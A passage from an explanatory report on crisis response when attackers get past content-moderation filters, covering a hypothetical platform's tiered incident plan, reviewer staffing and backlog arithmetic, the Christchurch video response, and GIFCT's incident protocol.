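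The commander doesn't review clips. Someone on the team logs every decision, with the time and the reason, because memories of a long night are unreliable.

The commander also decides, with the lawyer's advice, whether the incident is a crisis in Ofcom's sense. Wren treats this as separate from how badly the attack has affected the filter, because one missed livestream could threaten public safety, while ten thousand missed clips of an old boxing match would not.

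### Levels of response

Some respondents asked for graded levels, but Ofcom chose a single threshold. It argued that levels would complicate protocols, delay action while staff decided which level applied, and burden small companies. It lets companies add their own stages as long as they keep its basic division into before, during and after a crisis.

The case for levels is stronger for a defeated filter than for Ofcom's crises, which are serious by definition, because a popular joke or a labelling mistake may set off an alarm about a filter. With only one threshold, Wren would have to choose between suspending features over a false alarm and doing nothing until it was certain, so its plan has four levels.

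| Level | Trigger | Actions allowed | Who decides | Step down when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check | One unusual signal | Examine up to 50 items and preserve logs; change nothing for users | Duty analyst | The sample shows a harmless cause |
| 2. Limited | Staff confirm a group of misses, or police identify an item | Hold similar uploads for review, stop recommending similar clips, move moderators | Duty manager | 24 hours pass with no new misses of that kind and no backlog of held clips |
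| 3. Wide | Misses appear outside the held group, reviewers cannot keep up, or a public-safety crisis is likely | Lower the referral threshold in one category, limit the reach of new accounts, call in surge capacity | Incident commander | Audits of that category stay in the normal range for three days |
| 4. Service-wide | Staff cannot tell what is affected, or there is an immediate threat to life that narrower measures cannot contain | Suspend livestreaming or other features | Chief executive or named deputy | The team understands the cause and a partial reopening holds for 24 hours |

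The numbers are planning assumptions, which a real company would replace with its own. To address Ofcom's worry about delay, the plan lets staff skip levels, and if they disagree about which level applies, they start with the higher one and reconsider within an hour.

Measures at levels 2 to 4 expire after 12 hours unless the person in charge renews them. Otherwise a threshold that someone lowered during an attack could easily stay lowered for months.

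### A Saturday night at Wren

At 8:10 p.m. the near-copy detection software flags 60 similar clips that have passed the filter in half an hour. The duty analyst opens 20 of them, and 17 show the same brutal beating. At 8:45 the duty manager declares a level 2 incident.

**Containment** begins at once. Engineers hold any upload that resembles the clip until a moderator has seen it. They match loosely, so they hold about 200 uploads an hour, including news reports about the beating. Moderators release four in ten of these as innocent. If Wren had removed matches automatically, it would have wrongly removed about 80 clips an hour.

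**Human review** soon runs short of people. Eight moderators are on shift, and each clears about 40 items an hour, allowing for breaks. Five have to move to the held clips, which is the redeployment Ofcom describes. The other three can clear 120 items an hour, but ordinary work arrives at 230, so the normal queue grows by 110 items every hour. The manager calls in three more reviewers, just enough to stop the queue growing. The shift lead rotates people off the violent clips and schedules proper breaks and handovers, as Microsoft recommends.

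By 11 p.m. moderators are finding far fewer copies, so the measures seem to have worked. Then an analyst checks 120 recently published clips from new accounts and finds four violent ones that look nothing like the original. At the usual rate of 0.1%, a sample of that size would contain no violent clips almost nine times in ten. Somebody has switched to different clips, so the commander moves to level 3.

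The commander wants to lower the referral threshold for violence from 0.60 to 0.40. The plan requires the shift lead to estimate the extra work first. The change would add 350 items an hour and require nearly nine more reviewers, but only five are available. The commander and shift lead settle on 0.50, which adds about 200 items an hour.

The lower threshold would have caught only two of the four clips, because the other two scored below 0.20. To limit the damage from clips like those, Wren also caps the audience for clips from new accounts until a moderator has looked at them.

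The commander then asks whether this is a public-safety crisis. The clips show old assaults in another country, and nobody is calling for violence in the UK, so the team answers no and records its reasons. If the clips had included calls to gather outside a particular hostel, the answer might have been yes, even if the filter had missed only ten of them.

**Repair** starts that night too. Engineers use the moderators' decisions on the missed clips as labelled examples. They must test any new version of the filter before the commander approves it, and they must keep the old version ready to restore. Microsoft advises monitoring for a period after each stage of repair, because one successful test is weak evidence about a system whose behaviour varies.

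**Communication** needs care because the attackers can also read public statements. The press officer says that Wren is removing violent clips and that some uploads will take longer to appear, but does not explain how the filter failed or what the team has changed. Users whose clips Wren removes can appeal as usual. Inside the company, the commander sends a short update every two hours that separates what the team knows from what it suspects. Wren also sends fingerprints of the clips to other companies, which the attackers may target next.

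### Closing the incident and writing it up

Wren needs more evidence to lower the level than it needed to raise it. Four violent clips in a sample of 120 were enough to show that something was wrong, but a sample of 120 with no violent clips would only rule out a rate above about 2.5%, which is 25 times the normal rate. The commander therefore waits for larger audits, and Wren returns to level 2 on Wednesday and to normal on Thursday evening. The plan names who will then remove the audience cap, restore the old threshold and clear the ordinary backlog, because these jobs are easy to forget once the emergency is over.

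Ofcom suggests that the written analysis include a full log of decisions, an account of the measures taken and of contacts with outside bodies, and an assessment of whether the indicators, staffing and existing policies were good enough. Wren adds estimates of how many people saw the clips and how many innocent uploads the response delayed or removed. Both estimates are needed to judge whether the response did more good than harm.

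Its most useful finding is that nobody sampled what the filter had passed between 8:45 and 11 p.m., because every available reviewer was working on either the held clips or the ordinary queue. The new clips may have been spreading for two hours while the figures for the old ones improved. Wren most needed both human review and human audits during this period, so the revised plan reserves one reviewer for random audits throughout any incident, however long the queue.

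### Rehearsals

Ofcom's code does not list a rehearsal among the contents of a protocol, although Ofcom's cost estimates allow two days of training for each team member. Microsoft recommends rehearsing novel scenarios but does not explain how. Wren uses several kinds of exercise because they test different parts of the plan.

In a tabletop exercise, an organiser reads out events as they might unfold, and each team member explains what they would do. It takes an afternoon and is good at exposing confusion about who has authority. For example, the organiser might announce that the duty manager is on a flight, or that the police have called the general enquiries number. A tabletop exercise cannot show how quickly people would act, though, and participants tend to assume that every tool will work.

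Wren tests detection by putting previously removed clips into the auditors' private queue, without publishing them. It records how many the auditors catch and how long the warning takes to reach the duty manager. Auditors may recognise familiar material more easily, so a good result is only weak evidence that they would catch a new kind of clip.

Engineers practise changing and then restoring the thresholds on a copy of the system. They time both steps, since a measure that takes four hours to reverse is riskier than one that takes five minutes.

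The most revealing exercise is an unannounced call-out. At Wren's first one, on a Sunday morning, nine of the twelve on-call reviewers answer, but four of them have expired passwords. The other five are reviewing clips within the hour. Together they can clear 200 items an hour, but the plan assumed 480.

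## What can be done in the first hours, and has it worked?

A company that can find only five reviewers working on a Sunday morning has to slow the spread of harmful content before people can judge it. Containment measures are quick and blunt, and all of them also affect users who have done nothing wrong.

### The tools and who pays for them

An engineer can lower a threshold in a few minutes, but this won't catch content that scores far below the new threshold, like the two violent clips at Wren that scored under 0.20. It will also flag more innocent content that resembles the harmful kind. If the category is violence, many of the people affected will be reporters, human rights groups and film-makers.

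Fingerprint matching is narrower because it stops only copies of clips that a person has already judged, so it can't stop the first copy. In an NPR interview transcribed in KETR's *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings* (2019), Neal Mohan, who then held that job, pointed out that no reference file exists until an attack happens. Engineers can loosen the match to catch altered copies, but it then catches news reports too, as it did at Wren.

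Holding an upload until someone has reviewed it keeps it from an audience without deleting it. A quick review delays an innocent user by a few minutes, but with a slow one, a witness's video of a fire may appear after everyone has been evacuated. The operator also has to decide what happens to a held upload that is never reviewed, since publishing it defeats the purpose of the hold and deleting it removes it without review.

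Removing content without human review is the fastest option, but it leaves users to find the mistakes and appeal. It makes sense only if the review queue is delaying removal and the filter still recognises the attackers' content, since the filter won't remove content it scores as harmless.

Other tools restrict how content spreads. A rate limit caps how much one account can upload, send or share in an hour. It works well against a handful of accounts that post constantly, and a mail provider can use it to contain a hijacked mailbox. It barely slows thousands of people who each post one copy, and it hinders news agencies, busy shops and newsletters.

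Reduced recommendation leaves an item up but stops the service from offering it to people who did not ask for it. Anyone with a link can still open it. New creators suffer most because they have few followers and depend on recommendations. They may never find out why their audience disappeared.

Suspending search, or just the option to sort results by date, makes new copies harder to find, but it also hides other new material, including eyewitness footage. Suspending livestreaming prevents another broadcast but doesn't stop copies of the last one from spreading. It also blocks livestreams of concerts, church services and protests.

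Facebook rejected a milder measure, a short delay on live video like the one some television stations use. Rosen argued that a delay would not help because there are millions of broadcasts a day, and that it would slow down user reports and therefore the emergency services. The first argument holds only if nothing can pick out the few broadcasts worth checking during the delay. The second is better, although Facebook said that nobody reported the Christchurch broadcast while it was live.

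### What does one more catch cost?

Suppose a service receives a million uploads in a day, and 500 of them are copies of a violent video. At the normal threshold, the filter catches 300 of the copies (60%) and removes 100 innocent uploads. Engineers then lower the threshold, and the filter catches 450 copies (90%) but removes 5,000 innocent uploads. The change stops 150 more copies but causes 4,900 more wrongful removals, about 33 for each extra copy caught.

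The old threshold would have caught 300 of the 450 copies anyway. Someone defending the change might count those 300 as catches for the new threshold, dividing 5,000 by 450 to report 11 wrongful removals per catch.

Wrongly removing 33 posts for each extra copy caught might still be acceptable. If each of the 150 extra copies would have drawn 2,000 views, the change prevents 300,000 views of a killing, but if each would have drawn ten, it prevents only 1,500. In both cases, 4,900 people lose a post. An incident commander therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how many people are watching the copies that get through.

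The number of wrongful removals per extra catch also changes as the attack grows or fades. If the million uploads contained 5,000 copies instead of 500, and the catch rates stayed the same, the lower threshold would wrongly remove about three uploads for each extra copy it caught. With 50 copies, it would wrongly remove more than 320. A threshold that was easy to defend on the first evening may therefore be indefensible by the third, which is another reason for emergency thresholds to expire.

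Suppose the service keeps removing content automatically at the old threshold, but holds for human review the 5,050 uploads that only the lower threshold would catch. Suppose also that reviewers judge 95% of these uploads correctly, which may be optimistic.

| | Normal threshold | Lower threshold, automatic removal | Lower threshold, extra catches held for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack copies stopped | 300 | 450 | about 443 |
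| Innocent uploads removed | 100 | 5,000 | 345 |
| Innocent uploads delayed, then published | 0 | 0 | 4,655 |
| Items for reviewers | 0 | 0 | 5,050 |

Holding items for review reduces wrongful removals to fewer than two per extra copy caught, and still catches all but seven or eight of the extra copies. But thousands of innocent users have to wait, and reviewers have about 126 more hours of work at Wren's pace of 40 items an hour.

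How long users wait depends on staffing. If uploads arrive evenly through the day, the service holds about 210 an hour. The five reviewers who answered Wren's call-out could clear 200, so the queue would grow slowly. Three reviewers could clear only 120, and an upload held at the end of the day would wait about 18 hours.

### Facebook and the Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. Neither Facebook's filter nor a user report stopped the broadcast, and the company removed the video only after the police contacted it. Rosen said the filter failed because it had too few examples of such attacks to learn from. Facebook had trained its models on many thousands of videos in categories such as nudity and terrorist propaganda, but had very little footage of attacks like this one because they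 are rare.

Copies were already circulating by then. In the first 24 hours, people tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times, an average of 17 times a second. Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload, before anyone saw them there, and removed about 300,000 others after they had appeared.

Fingerprint matching made this possible. The copies fell into roughly 800 known variants, so a decision about one variant could apply to nearly 1,900 copies on average. No team of reviewers could have judged 17 videos a second one by one. However, a person or a system had to find each variant first, and new ones kept appearing as people altered the video, some to avoid detection and others unintentionally.

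Copies also kept arriving from outside. Television channels and websites broadcast parts of the video, and Rosen believed that news reports that it existed led more people to look for it. Some people shared it because they admired the killer, others out of curiosity or to condemn him, and a filter that matches the footage cannot distinguish between these motives.

Judging each of the 300,000 copies that got through would have taken about 7,500 hours at Wren's pace. Rosen did not report how many views those copies drew, but an average of 50 each would total 15 million.

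Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, later wrote to the *New Zealand Herald* that the company had to do more. According to DW, a German broadcaster, she promised stricter rules on who could use Facebook's live video. Such rules might prevent some broadcasts, but they would not have helped with the 300,000 copies.

### Why did YouTube stop waiting for its moderators?

YouTube had prepared for this sort of crisis. The Independent's *New Zealand shooting*, which republished a Washington Post interview with Mohan, describes a team of senior "incident commanders" and an "intel desk" that looked for emerging problems on YouTube and other sites. When the video appeared on Thursday evening, California time, software began putting established news sources at the top of search results, and engineers immediately fingerprinted the original.

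This was not enough. Altered copies got past the matching software, and at times people were uploading about one a second. For hours, anyone could find the footage by searching for "New Zealand".

Normally, YouTube's software flagged a suspect video and a moderator decided whether to remove it. During the night, Mohan and other executives suspended moderator review, so the software removed flagged videos by itself. Elizabeth Dwoskin, a Washington Post reporter, said in PBS's *How social media platforms reacted to viral video of New Zealand shootings* that the company had never done this before. By midday Friday Mohan was still dissatisfied, and YouTube disabled the option to search for recent uploads. Tubefilter (2019) explained that this gave the company more time to find new copies before viewers did.

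About 24 hours after the attack, officials felt that the problem was increasingly under control, but they kept the measures in place for longer. On Monday 18 March, Engadget's *A New Zealand shooting video hit YouTube every second this weekend* (2019) reported that moderators were still out of the process and the search option was still off.

YouTube's response is a problem for plans that fall back on human review, because YouTube did the opposite. Mohan attributed the decision to the volume of uploads. Yet at one upload a second, 90 people working at Wren's pace could judge all 3,600 uploads an hour, and Google had announced plans to employ up to 10,000 moderators. The queue must also have contained news reports and other near-matches, perhaps a great many, but a shortage of people is still unlikely to be the whole explanation. A flagged video could stay up while it waited for a moderator,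 so even with a short queue, people had time to watch it and copy it again.

YouTube removed flagged videos and invited appeals. This saved its moderators' time, since they had to look only at cases where somebody complained, but wrongly removed videos stayed down if their uploaders did not appeal. YouTube could instead have hidden flagged videos until a moderator had seen them. Viewers would have noticed no difference, and innocent uploaders would have got their videos back without having to ask.

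The decision is also a weaker argument against human review than it seems. YouTube's software was still finding many of the copies, and moderators were slowing their removal. Taking moderators out of the queue did nothing about the copies the software missed, which people still had to look for. Increasing human review, as Comiter advises, makes sense when a filter no longer recognises the content, while bypassing it makes sense when the filter recognises the content faster than people can confirm it. This attack caused both problems at once.

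### The industry protocol

A video that one service removes can return from another, so companies have tried to share their decisions through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Four companies founded the forum in 2017, and it had 44 members by November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026).

GIFCT's main tool is a shared database of fingerprints. Suppose Discord finds a video of an attack, computes its fingerprint and adds it to the database, without sharing any information about the user. If someone then uploads the same video to Pinterest, Pinterest's software can find the match and refer the upload to a person. Pinterest decides what to do under its own rules. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), adding a fingerprint never triggers a removal on another member's service.

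This protects users from one company's mistakes, provided the second company checks. There is little other quality control. At the end of 2025, members had given feedback on only about 2% of the database's 2.4 million fingerprints, although nearly all of that feedback was favourable.

Coverage is also incomplete. X left GIFCT in 2025. TikTok joined that year, but the annual report does not list it among the members that were using the database or connecting to it.

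GIFCT added an emergency protocol after Christchurch and first activated the finished version in October 2019, when a gunman livestreamed an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. It has since used the protocol for livestreamed attacks in places including Buffalo, New York, in 2022 and Pirkkala, Finland, in 2025. Since a revision in September 2025, the version for footage made by an attacker has been called a Perpetrator Content Incident. GIFCT's board must approve each activation. GIFCT then alerts all members and the government concerned, and members share fingerprints of the footage. GIFCT closes the incident when enough time has passed and members report that upload attempts have subsided.

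GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 28 activations of all types in 2026 up to 10 November, twice as many as in all of 2025. Ten were Perpetrator Content Incidents, six of them between 14 September and 21 October. The increase is probably due more to events than to weaker filters. *How the true crime community is fueling a global school violence crisis*, by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, links at least 22 school attacks in 15 countries between August and October to an online subculture of people fascinated by killers.

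GIFCT publishes times and counts for these incidents in short notices, such as *Incident Response* (2026) on an attack in northern Italy. The table shows nine of them.

| Incident | Activated (US Eastern time) | Hours open | Distinct items added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow Oblast, Russia | 16 December 2025, 8:32 a.m. | 32 | 6,681 |
| Trescore Balneario, Italy | 27 March 2026, 9:20 a.m. | 32 | 45 |
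| San Diego, US | 19 May 2026, 11:18 a.m. | 46 | 110 |
| Montreal, Canada | 23 June 2026, 5:38 a.m. | 34 | 6 |
| Schongau, Germany | 8 July 2026, 3:22 p.m. | 23 | 4 |
| Banga, Philippines | 18 September 2026, 3:00 p.m. | 72 | 3 |
| Rome, Italy | 21 September 2026, 3:11 p.m. | 23 | 42 |
| Bistrița, Romania | 19 October 2026, 12:24 p.m. | 28 | 3 |
| Kuching, Malaysia | 21 October 2026, 8:46 a.m. | 31 | 826 |

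The protocol seems too slow for the first hours of some attacks. GIFCT's list dates the San Diego incident to 18 May, but GIFCT activated the protocol late the next morning. The list dates the Montreal incident to 22 June, and GIFCT says it activated the protocol at 5:38 a.m. on 23 June. If the list shows the day of each attack, the footage may have circulated for hours before the activation. Members were already exchanging information by then, so they did not have to wait for the activation, but a company that used it as its alert would start late.

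Incidents can also come in quick succession. GIFCT closed its incident for Banga only 39 minutes before opening one for Rome. A month later, the Kuching incident started sixteen hours after the Bistrița incident ended. A plan that relies on reviewers having a quiet week to recover could fail on the second attack.

The counts of distinct items are hard to interpret. GIFCT recorded three in Bistrița, and about 826 in an incident it opened for Kuching two days later. A low count could mean that members stopped the footage early, that few people wanted to share it, or that few members were looking. GIFCT recorded only four items for Schongau, and we can't tell from that number whether the response succeeded or the attack attracted little interest.

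Totals for older attacks also show only how many fingerprints companies added and kept, not how many people saw the footage. By the end of 2025 the database held 90,772 fingerprints labelled Christchurch, 46,280 labelled Buffalo and 32,258 labelled Halle. The largest number, 119,764, was for a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India.

The counting may not be consistent either. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2025) reported about 6,681 distinct items for the attack in Moscow Oblast, but the annual report gives 6,652 fingerprints for it. The whole database has about six fingerprints for every distinct item, so the fingerprint count should be much higher than the item count. Members can delete fingerprints, which might explain part of the gap.

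Sharing fingerprints does not keep footage off the internet, or even off every member's service. A recording of the San Diego livestream later appeared on Discord and on a gore site, according to ISD's *The San Diego mosque shooting and the rise of online subcultures*. Discord uses the shared database, and the gore site's operators presumably want such footage.

### Did the measures work?

Nobody knows what would have happened in March 2019 if Facebook and YouTube had done less. No similar platform left copies of the video alone for comparison, and interest in a video tends to fade anyway. YouTube was calmer on Friday evening, but it changed its matching, search and removal process within about a day, so we can't tell which changes helped.

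The best evidence is for blocking at upload. A blocked copy gets no views on that service, so Facebook's 1.2 million blocked uploads are a direct count of what the tool did. The count overstates how many separate videos Facebook kept out, because someone whose upload fails may try again. It also leaves out people who gave up on Facebook and posted the video elsewhere.

The percentage calculated from that count is less reliable. Facebook blocked 80% of the copies it eventually found, but nobody knows how many it never found. If another 300,000 stayed up, it blocked 67% of all copies.

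The companies supplied all these figures and chose what to leave out. YouTube declined to tell the Washington Post how many videos it had removed, although Mohan told NPR that the number was in the tens of thousands. Neither company said how many innocent videos it had removed, so outsiders can't calculate how many were taken down for each additional violating video caught.

Outside searches are a partial check, because they can show that a service has missed something but not how much. In October 2026 TikTok removed 37 videos linked to white supremacist attacks after campaigners reported them, according to GPAHE's *Following Intervention, TikTok Removes 37 Videos Linked to White Supremacist Attacks* (2026). Some were recreations of mass shootings made in a video game, which a fingerprint of the real footage would not match. GIFCT's protocol would not have covered the recreations either,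 since it is for footage that attackers make themselves. A review that GIFCT commissioned before its 2025 revision recorded widespread concern about AI-generated content around attacks, which falls into the same gap.

An operator can learn more from its own incidents than from these public accounts. It can record the minute each measure starts, audit a random sample of published content before and after, and count the views copies receive before removal. If it introduces the measures an hour or two apart, it has some chance of distinguishing their effects. To test a mild measure, such as recommending suspect items less often, it could also exempt a random tenth of them and compare their views with the rest. That experiment would be reasonable for a flood of spam, but few people would accept it for footage of a killing.

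### Footage that should have stayed up

Mohan expected YouTube's automatic removals to catch legitimate news organisations, and they did. His remedy was that publishers could appeal and YouTube would then restore their videos. A large broadcaster has staff who know how to appeal, but a bystander may not know how, and news loses much of its value while an appeal is pending.

Facebook treated news differently, banning the Christchurch footage even when people shared it to raise awareness or a news report included only a segment. Under that rule, removing a broadcaster's report was correct, so it would not appear in any count of wrongful removals. An emergency rule can therefore make a company's error rate look better while the company is removing more journalism. There was a serious case for the ban, because every broadcast clip could become a source of new copies, but a plan should require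 the company to record such removals separately so that someone can review them afterwards.

Human rights footage is especially vulnerable to removal because it often looks like the violence that the rules prohibit. Meta removed two videos from Iran that two Instagram users posted in February 2026, a month after the authorities there had violently suppressed protests and cut off internet access. One user, who claimed to be a professional journalist, posted a video of a hospital in Tehran. The other posted a video of a morgue in Mashhad to help people find the bodies of relatives.

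Meta's rules allow people to share graphic footage to raise awareness of abuses, and the captions on both videos warned viewers and explained the context. Meta admitted that removing the videos was a mistake only after the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, raised the two cases. It then restored the videos for adults only, behind a warning screen. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* appeared on 1 September, at least six months after the users posted the videos.

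Two cases cannot establish how often this happens, and neither involved a filter under attack. But they show how a mistake can survive the ordinary appeals process during a crisis, when a lower threshold for removal would produce many more like it. Companies keep removed material for a limited time, partly because of privacy law, so some mistakes may become permanent. A plan that includes automatic removal should therefore also specify who will preserve disputed footage until someone has reviewed it.

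## How many people does it take, and what does it cost?

Every upload that a company holds, and every appeal against an automatic removal, takes up somebody's time. To estimate how much, multiply the number of items by the handling time and divide by the productive hours in a shift:

shifts = items × handling time ÷ productive hours

If 300,000 items take a minute each to review, the work takes 5,000 hours. A reviewer on an eight-hour shift may have six productive hours after breaks, handovers and training, so the job would fill about 830 shifts.

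The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on which items they check. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today's summary of the company's EU report. Checking those 98 million automatic removals at a minute each would have taken about 2,400 full-time reviewers. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU, so adding that many would be a large but not absurd expansion.

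The filter had caught those uploads, though. If it no longer recognises some kind of content, people have to look for that content among everything it passed. TikTok's users publish roughly 460 million videos a day worldwide. Watching one minute of each would take 1.3 million shifts a day, or about two million employees allowing for days off. People can take over from a filter only if something else, such as a cluster of near-copies or a suspicious group of accounts, first narrows the search.

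### A two-day attack and a month of backlog

A hypothetical service normally refers 50,000 items a day to reviewers who can clear 60,000. An attack raises arrivals to 200,000 a day for two days. Over those two days, 400,000 items arrive and the reviewers clear 120,000, leaving a backlog of 280,000. Once arrivals return to normal, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 10,000 items a day, so clearing it takes 28 days.

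If the company doubles its capacity to 120,000 items a day from the first day, only 160,000 items are left when the attack ends. Spare capacity is then 70,000 items a day, seven times what it was, and the company clears the backlog in just over two days.

| When capacity doubles | Left over when the attack ends | Days to clear it | Longest wait, first come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 160,000 | 2.3 | 32 hours |
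| Day 2 | 220,000 | 3.1 | 44 hours |
| Day 3 | 280,000 | 4 | 56 hours |
| Day 10 | 280,000 | 10 | 112 hours |
| Never | 280,000 | 28 | 112 hours |

Late help is still worth having. Even reviewers who start a week after the attack cut the clearing time from 28 days to ten.

The company needs the 10,000 items a day of spare capacity to clear the backlog quickly, though a finance department may see it as waste. If the company had cut capacity to 55,000 items a day, the backlog would last 58 days, and at 50,000 it would never clear. Handling time matters just as much, because reviewers may well be slower on content designed to look innocent. If the extra 300,000 items took two minutes each instead of one, the backlog would also last 58 days.

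Fingerprint matching can help more than recruitment if the attack consists mostly of copies. If matching settled 80% of the extra items, the existing staff could clear the remaining 40,000 in four days, which is as fast as doubling the workforce on the third day. If every item is different, the company needs 167 extra reviewers a day, or about 715 shifts in all if they start on the first day.

### Which items should reviewers see first?

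First come, first served is a poor rule during an attack, because a video with 5,000 viewers an hour may be waiting behind a thousand that nobody is watching. A better rule is to rank items by the harm that a minute of review is likely to prevent:

priority = chance that the item is harmful × views per hour × severity ÷ minutes to review

Severity is a weight that the policy team chooses in advance. The numbers below are invented.

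| Item | Chance harmful | Views per hour | Severity | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livestream of a possible assault | 30% | 5,000 | 10 | 3 | 5,000 |
| Probable copy of a violent clip | 90% | 200 | 10 | 0.5 | 3,600 |
| Reported insult in a comment | 60% | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 24 |
| Upload on hold | 60% | 0 | 10 | 1.5 | 0 |

The livestream comes first even though it is probably innocent. The held upload comes last because nobody can see it, and under this formula alone it could wait for ever. But it has a 40% chance of being innocent, so the company also needs a maximum wait for held items or a separate weight for the harm from delay.

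The estimated chance that an item is harmful usually comes from the filter's score, which an attacker has learned to lower. During an attack, reports, unusually fast viewing and account age should therefore count for more. View counts are a bad guide to fraud and other harms that affect one victim at a time, so a marketplace might use the money at risk instead.

Platforms can prioritise reports from trusted flaggers, the expert organisations that EU regulators have approved to report illegal content, with little effort. The eight largest social networks together received only 795 a month in the second half of 2025, according to Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of the companies' EU reports. But trusted flaggers' reports seem to vary in usefulness. Pinterest took 96 actions for every 100 items they reported,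 while Facebook took three. Many of the reports to Facebook concerned scams, and the companies may count items differently, so the gap does not prove that Facebook's flaggers were wrong.

Appeals are a much bigger job. In the EU, TikTok received about 2.5 million complaints a month about its moderation decisions and fully reversed 46% of the disputed decisions. At one minute per complaint, reviewing them all would take about 370 full-time people. If reviewers always handled harmful content first, wrongly removed posts would stay down the longest, so appeals need a fixed share of reviewers' time even during an attack.

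### Where can extra reviewers come from?

**Reassigned staff** are the quickest source of extra people. Snap, which owns Snapchat, told Ofcom that its crisis protocol already reassigns moderators. The fact-checking charity Full Fact thought Ofcom's assumed crisis team of five to ten people was too small, and cited a large social media company that had used more than 100 staff during the 2024 UK riots. Ofcom replied that its figure covered only a core team, and that reassigned moderators would be additional.

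Moving people to auditing adds no capacity overall, so some of their usual work has to wait. A company can postpone spam reports for two days without much harm, but it can't safely postpone reports of child abuse or threats of suicide. The plan should list which work can wait and for how long.

Cross-trained employees add capacity. Customer support agents or advertising reviewers could learn one category, such as graphic violence, and practise it for a day every few months. They wouldn't need to know the whole rulebook, because experienced moderators could keep the difficult cases. Borrowing the auditors is risky, since Wren lost track of the second wave of clips when all its reviewers were busy with the first.

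**Contractors on retainer** receive a fee to keep reviewers available. The contract should specify how many reviewers it covers, which languages they work in, how soon they can start, and whether other clients share them. Footage of an attack often reaches several platforms on the same evening, so a contractor that has promised the same 100 reviewers to four companies may have only 25 for each.

**Staff in other time zones** make nights and weekends easier to cover. A team in Manila can work through its morning while London sleeps. This doesn't reduce the total hours worked, and reviewers far away may miss the significance of a local slogan or street name.

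Some limits apply to all four sources. Reviewers who will see police intelligence may need security clearance, which can take weeks, so the company has to arrange it before an attack. New recruits have to learn the rules, which takes experienced colleagues away from the queue. Overtime can add hours immediately, but long shifts watching violent footage can harm reviewers.

Turnout is another limit. Only five of Wren's twelve on-call reviewers were working within the hour. A company with the same turnout would need about 400 reviewers on call to have 167 working in that time.

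### How many speak the right language?

Even a thousand spare reviewers are of little use against an attack in Estonian if none of them reads Estonian. The EU's largest platforms must publish details of their moderators' qualifications and languages at least every six months, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The table shows some of the figures the Danish study compiled for July to December 2025.

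| Language | Facebook and Instagram (shared) | TikTok | YouTube | Snapchat | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 704 | 421 | 266 | 253 | 55 |
| German | 659 | 366 | 316 | 89 | 43 |
| Polish | 126 | 50 | 291 | 49 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 62 | 28 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| Danish | 25 | 11 | 24 | 56 | 0 |
| Estonian | 3 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Maltese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about 4.8 full-time employees, assuming eight-hour shifts and the 228 working days a year that Ofcom uses. TikTok's 11 Danish speakers could therefore keep about two people on duty at all times, while its four Estonian speakers could not fully cover one position. If all 11 Danish speakers worked on the same day and did nothing else, they could review about 4,000 items at a minute each.

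The number of speakers explains part of the difference, but *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found substantial gaps even relative to the amount of content in each language. Moderator numbers can also change quickly. In 2023, TikTok had 27 Danish-speaking moderators and Snapchat had 15. Two years later, Snapchat had 56.

The real capacity may be lower than the table suggests. The Danish study notes that platforms count people rather than full-time jobs, and that some count a multilingual moderator once for each language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found other problems in the same reports. For example, Meta's moderators for Spanish and Portuguese also handle content from outside the EU, and X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than its total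 number of moderators.

The table may understate YouTube's capacity, because the company reported another 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do. They could presumably judge a silent video of a beating, but not whether a caption condemns or celebrates it.

Snapchat's coverage is also unclear. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Snapchat's hate speech moderation report under code of conduct* describes round-the-clock human review in all 24 official EU languages. The Danish study counted Snapchat moderators for only 13. Translation software might explain the difference, since the EU count includes only people with at least an upper-intermediate command of the language.

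In the next round of reports, from August 2026, TikTok's total fell to 3,738, from 6,354 in October 2024. Meta's fell to about 5,900, from about 7,700 in the previous report, according to Social Media Today. A plan that relies on last year's list of Hungarian speakers may be out of date.

### Can a company meet its legal deadlines?

The strictest deadline is in the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content, which gives a platform one hour to remove an item after a national authority orders it to. Before its first order, a company normally gets at least 12 hours' notice of the procedure. No queue in the table above could meet a one-hour limit, but an order identifies the item, so nobody has to search for it. The company needs someone on duty at all hours who can open the order and remove the item.

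For most other illegal content, the EU's Digital Services Act sets no deadline in hours. Snap has a 48-hour target for responding to trusted flaggers' reports. At an event described by Better Internet for Kids (2026), it said that it had set this target itself, for complex cases, and that its median response was much faster. Under a voluntary EU code on hate speech, companies should review at least two-thirds of reports from designated monitoring organisations within 24 hours.

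A 24-hour target seems achievable in normal conditions. TikTok reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours, according to Social Media Today's account of TikTok's hate-speech report for the second half of 2025. In the backlog example, though, a company that reviewed items in the order they arrived and added no staff would miss the target for everything that arrived from about ten hours into the attack until 22 days after it ended.

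The UK's Online Safety Act requires companies to have proportionate systems designed to take illegal content down "swiftly" once they know about it. That general duty sets no fixed time limit, but a 28-day backlog of known illegal posts would be hard to defend.

The United States has no general deadline for removing harmful posts, but the Take It Down Act sets one for intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours from a valid request to remove the image, and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. If these requests joined the ordinary queue in the example, the company would meet the limit if it doubled capacity on the second day, when the longest wait is 44 hours, but not if it did so on the third, when the longest wait is 56 hours. Requests with legal deadlines should have their own queue, and the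 people who run it should have trained deputies.

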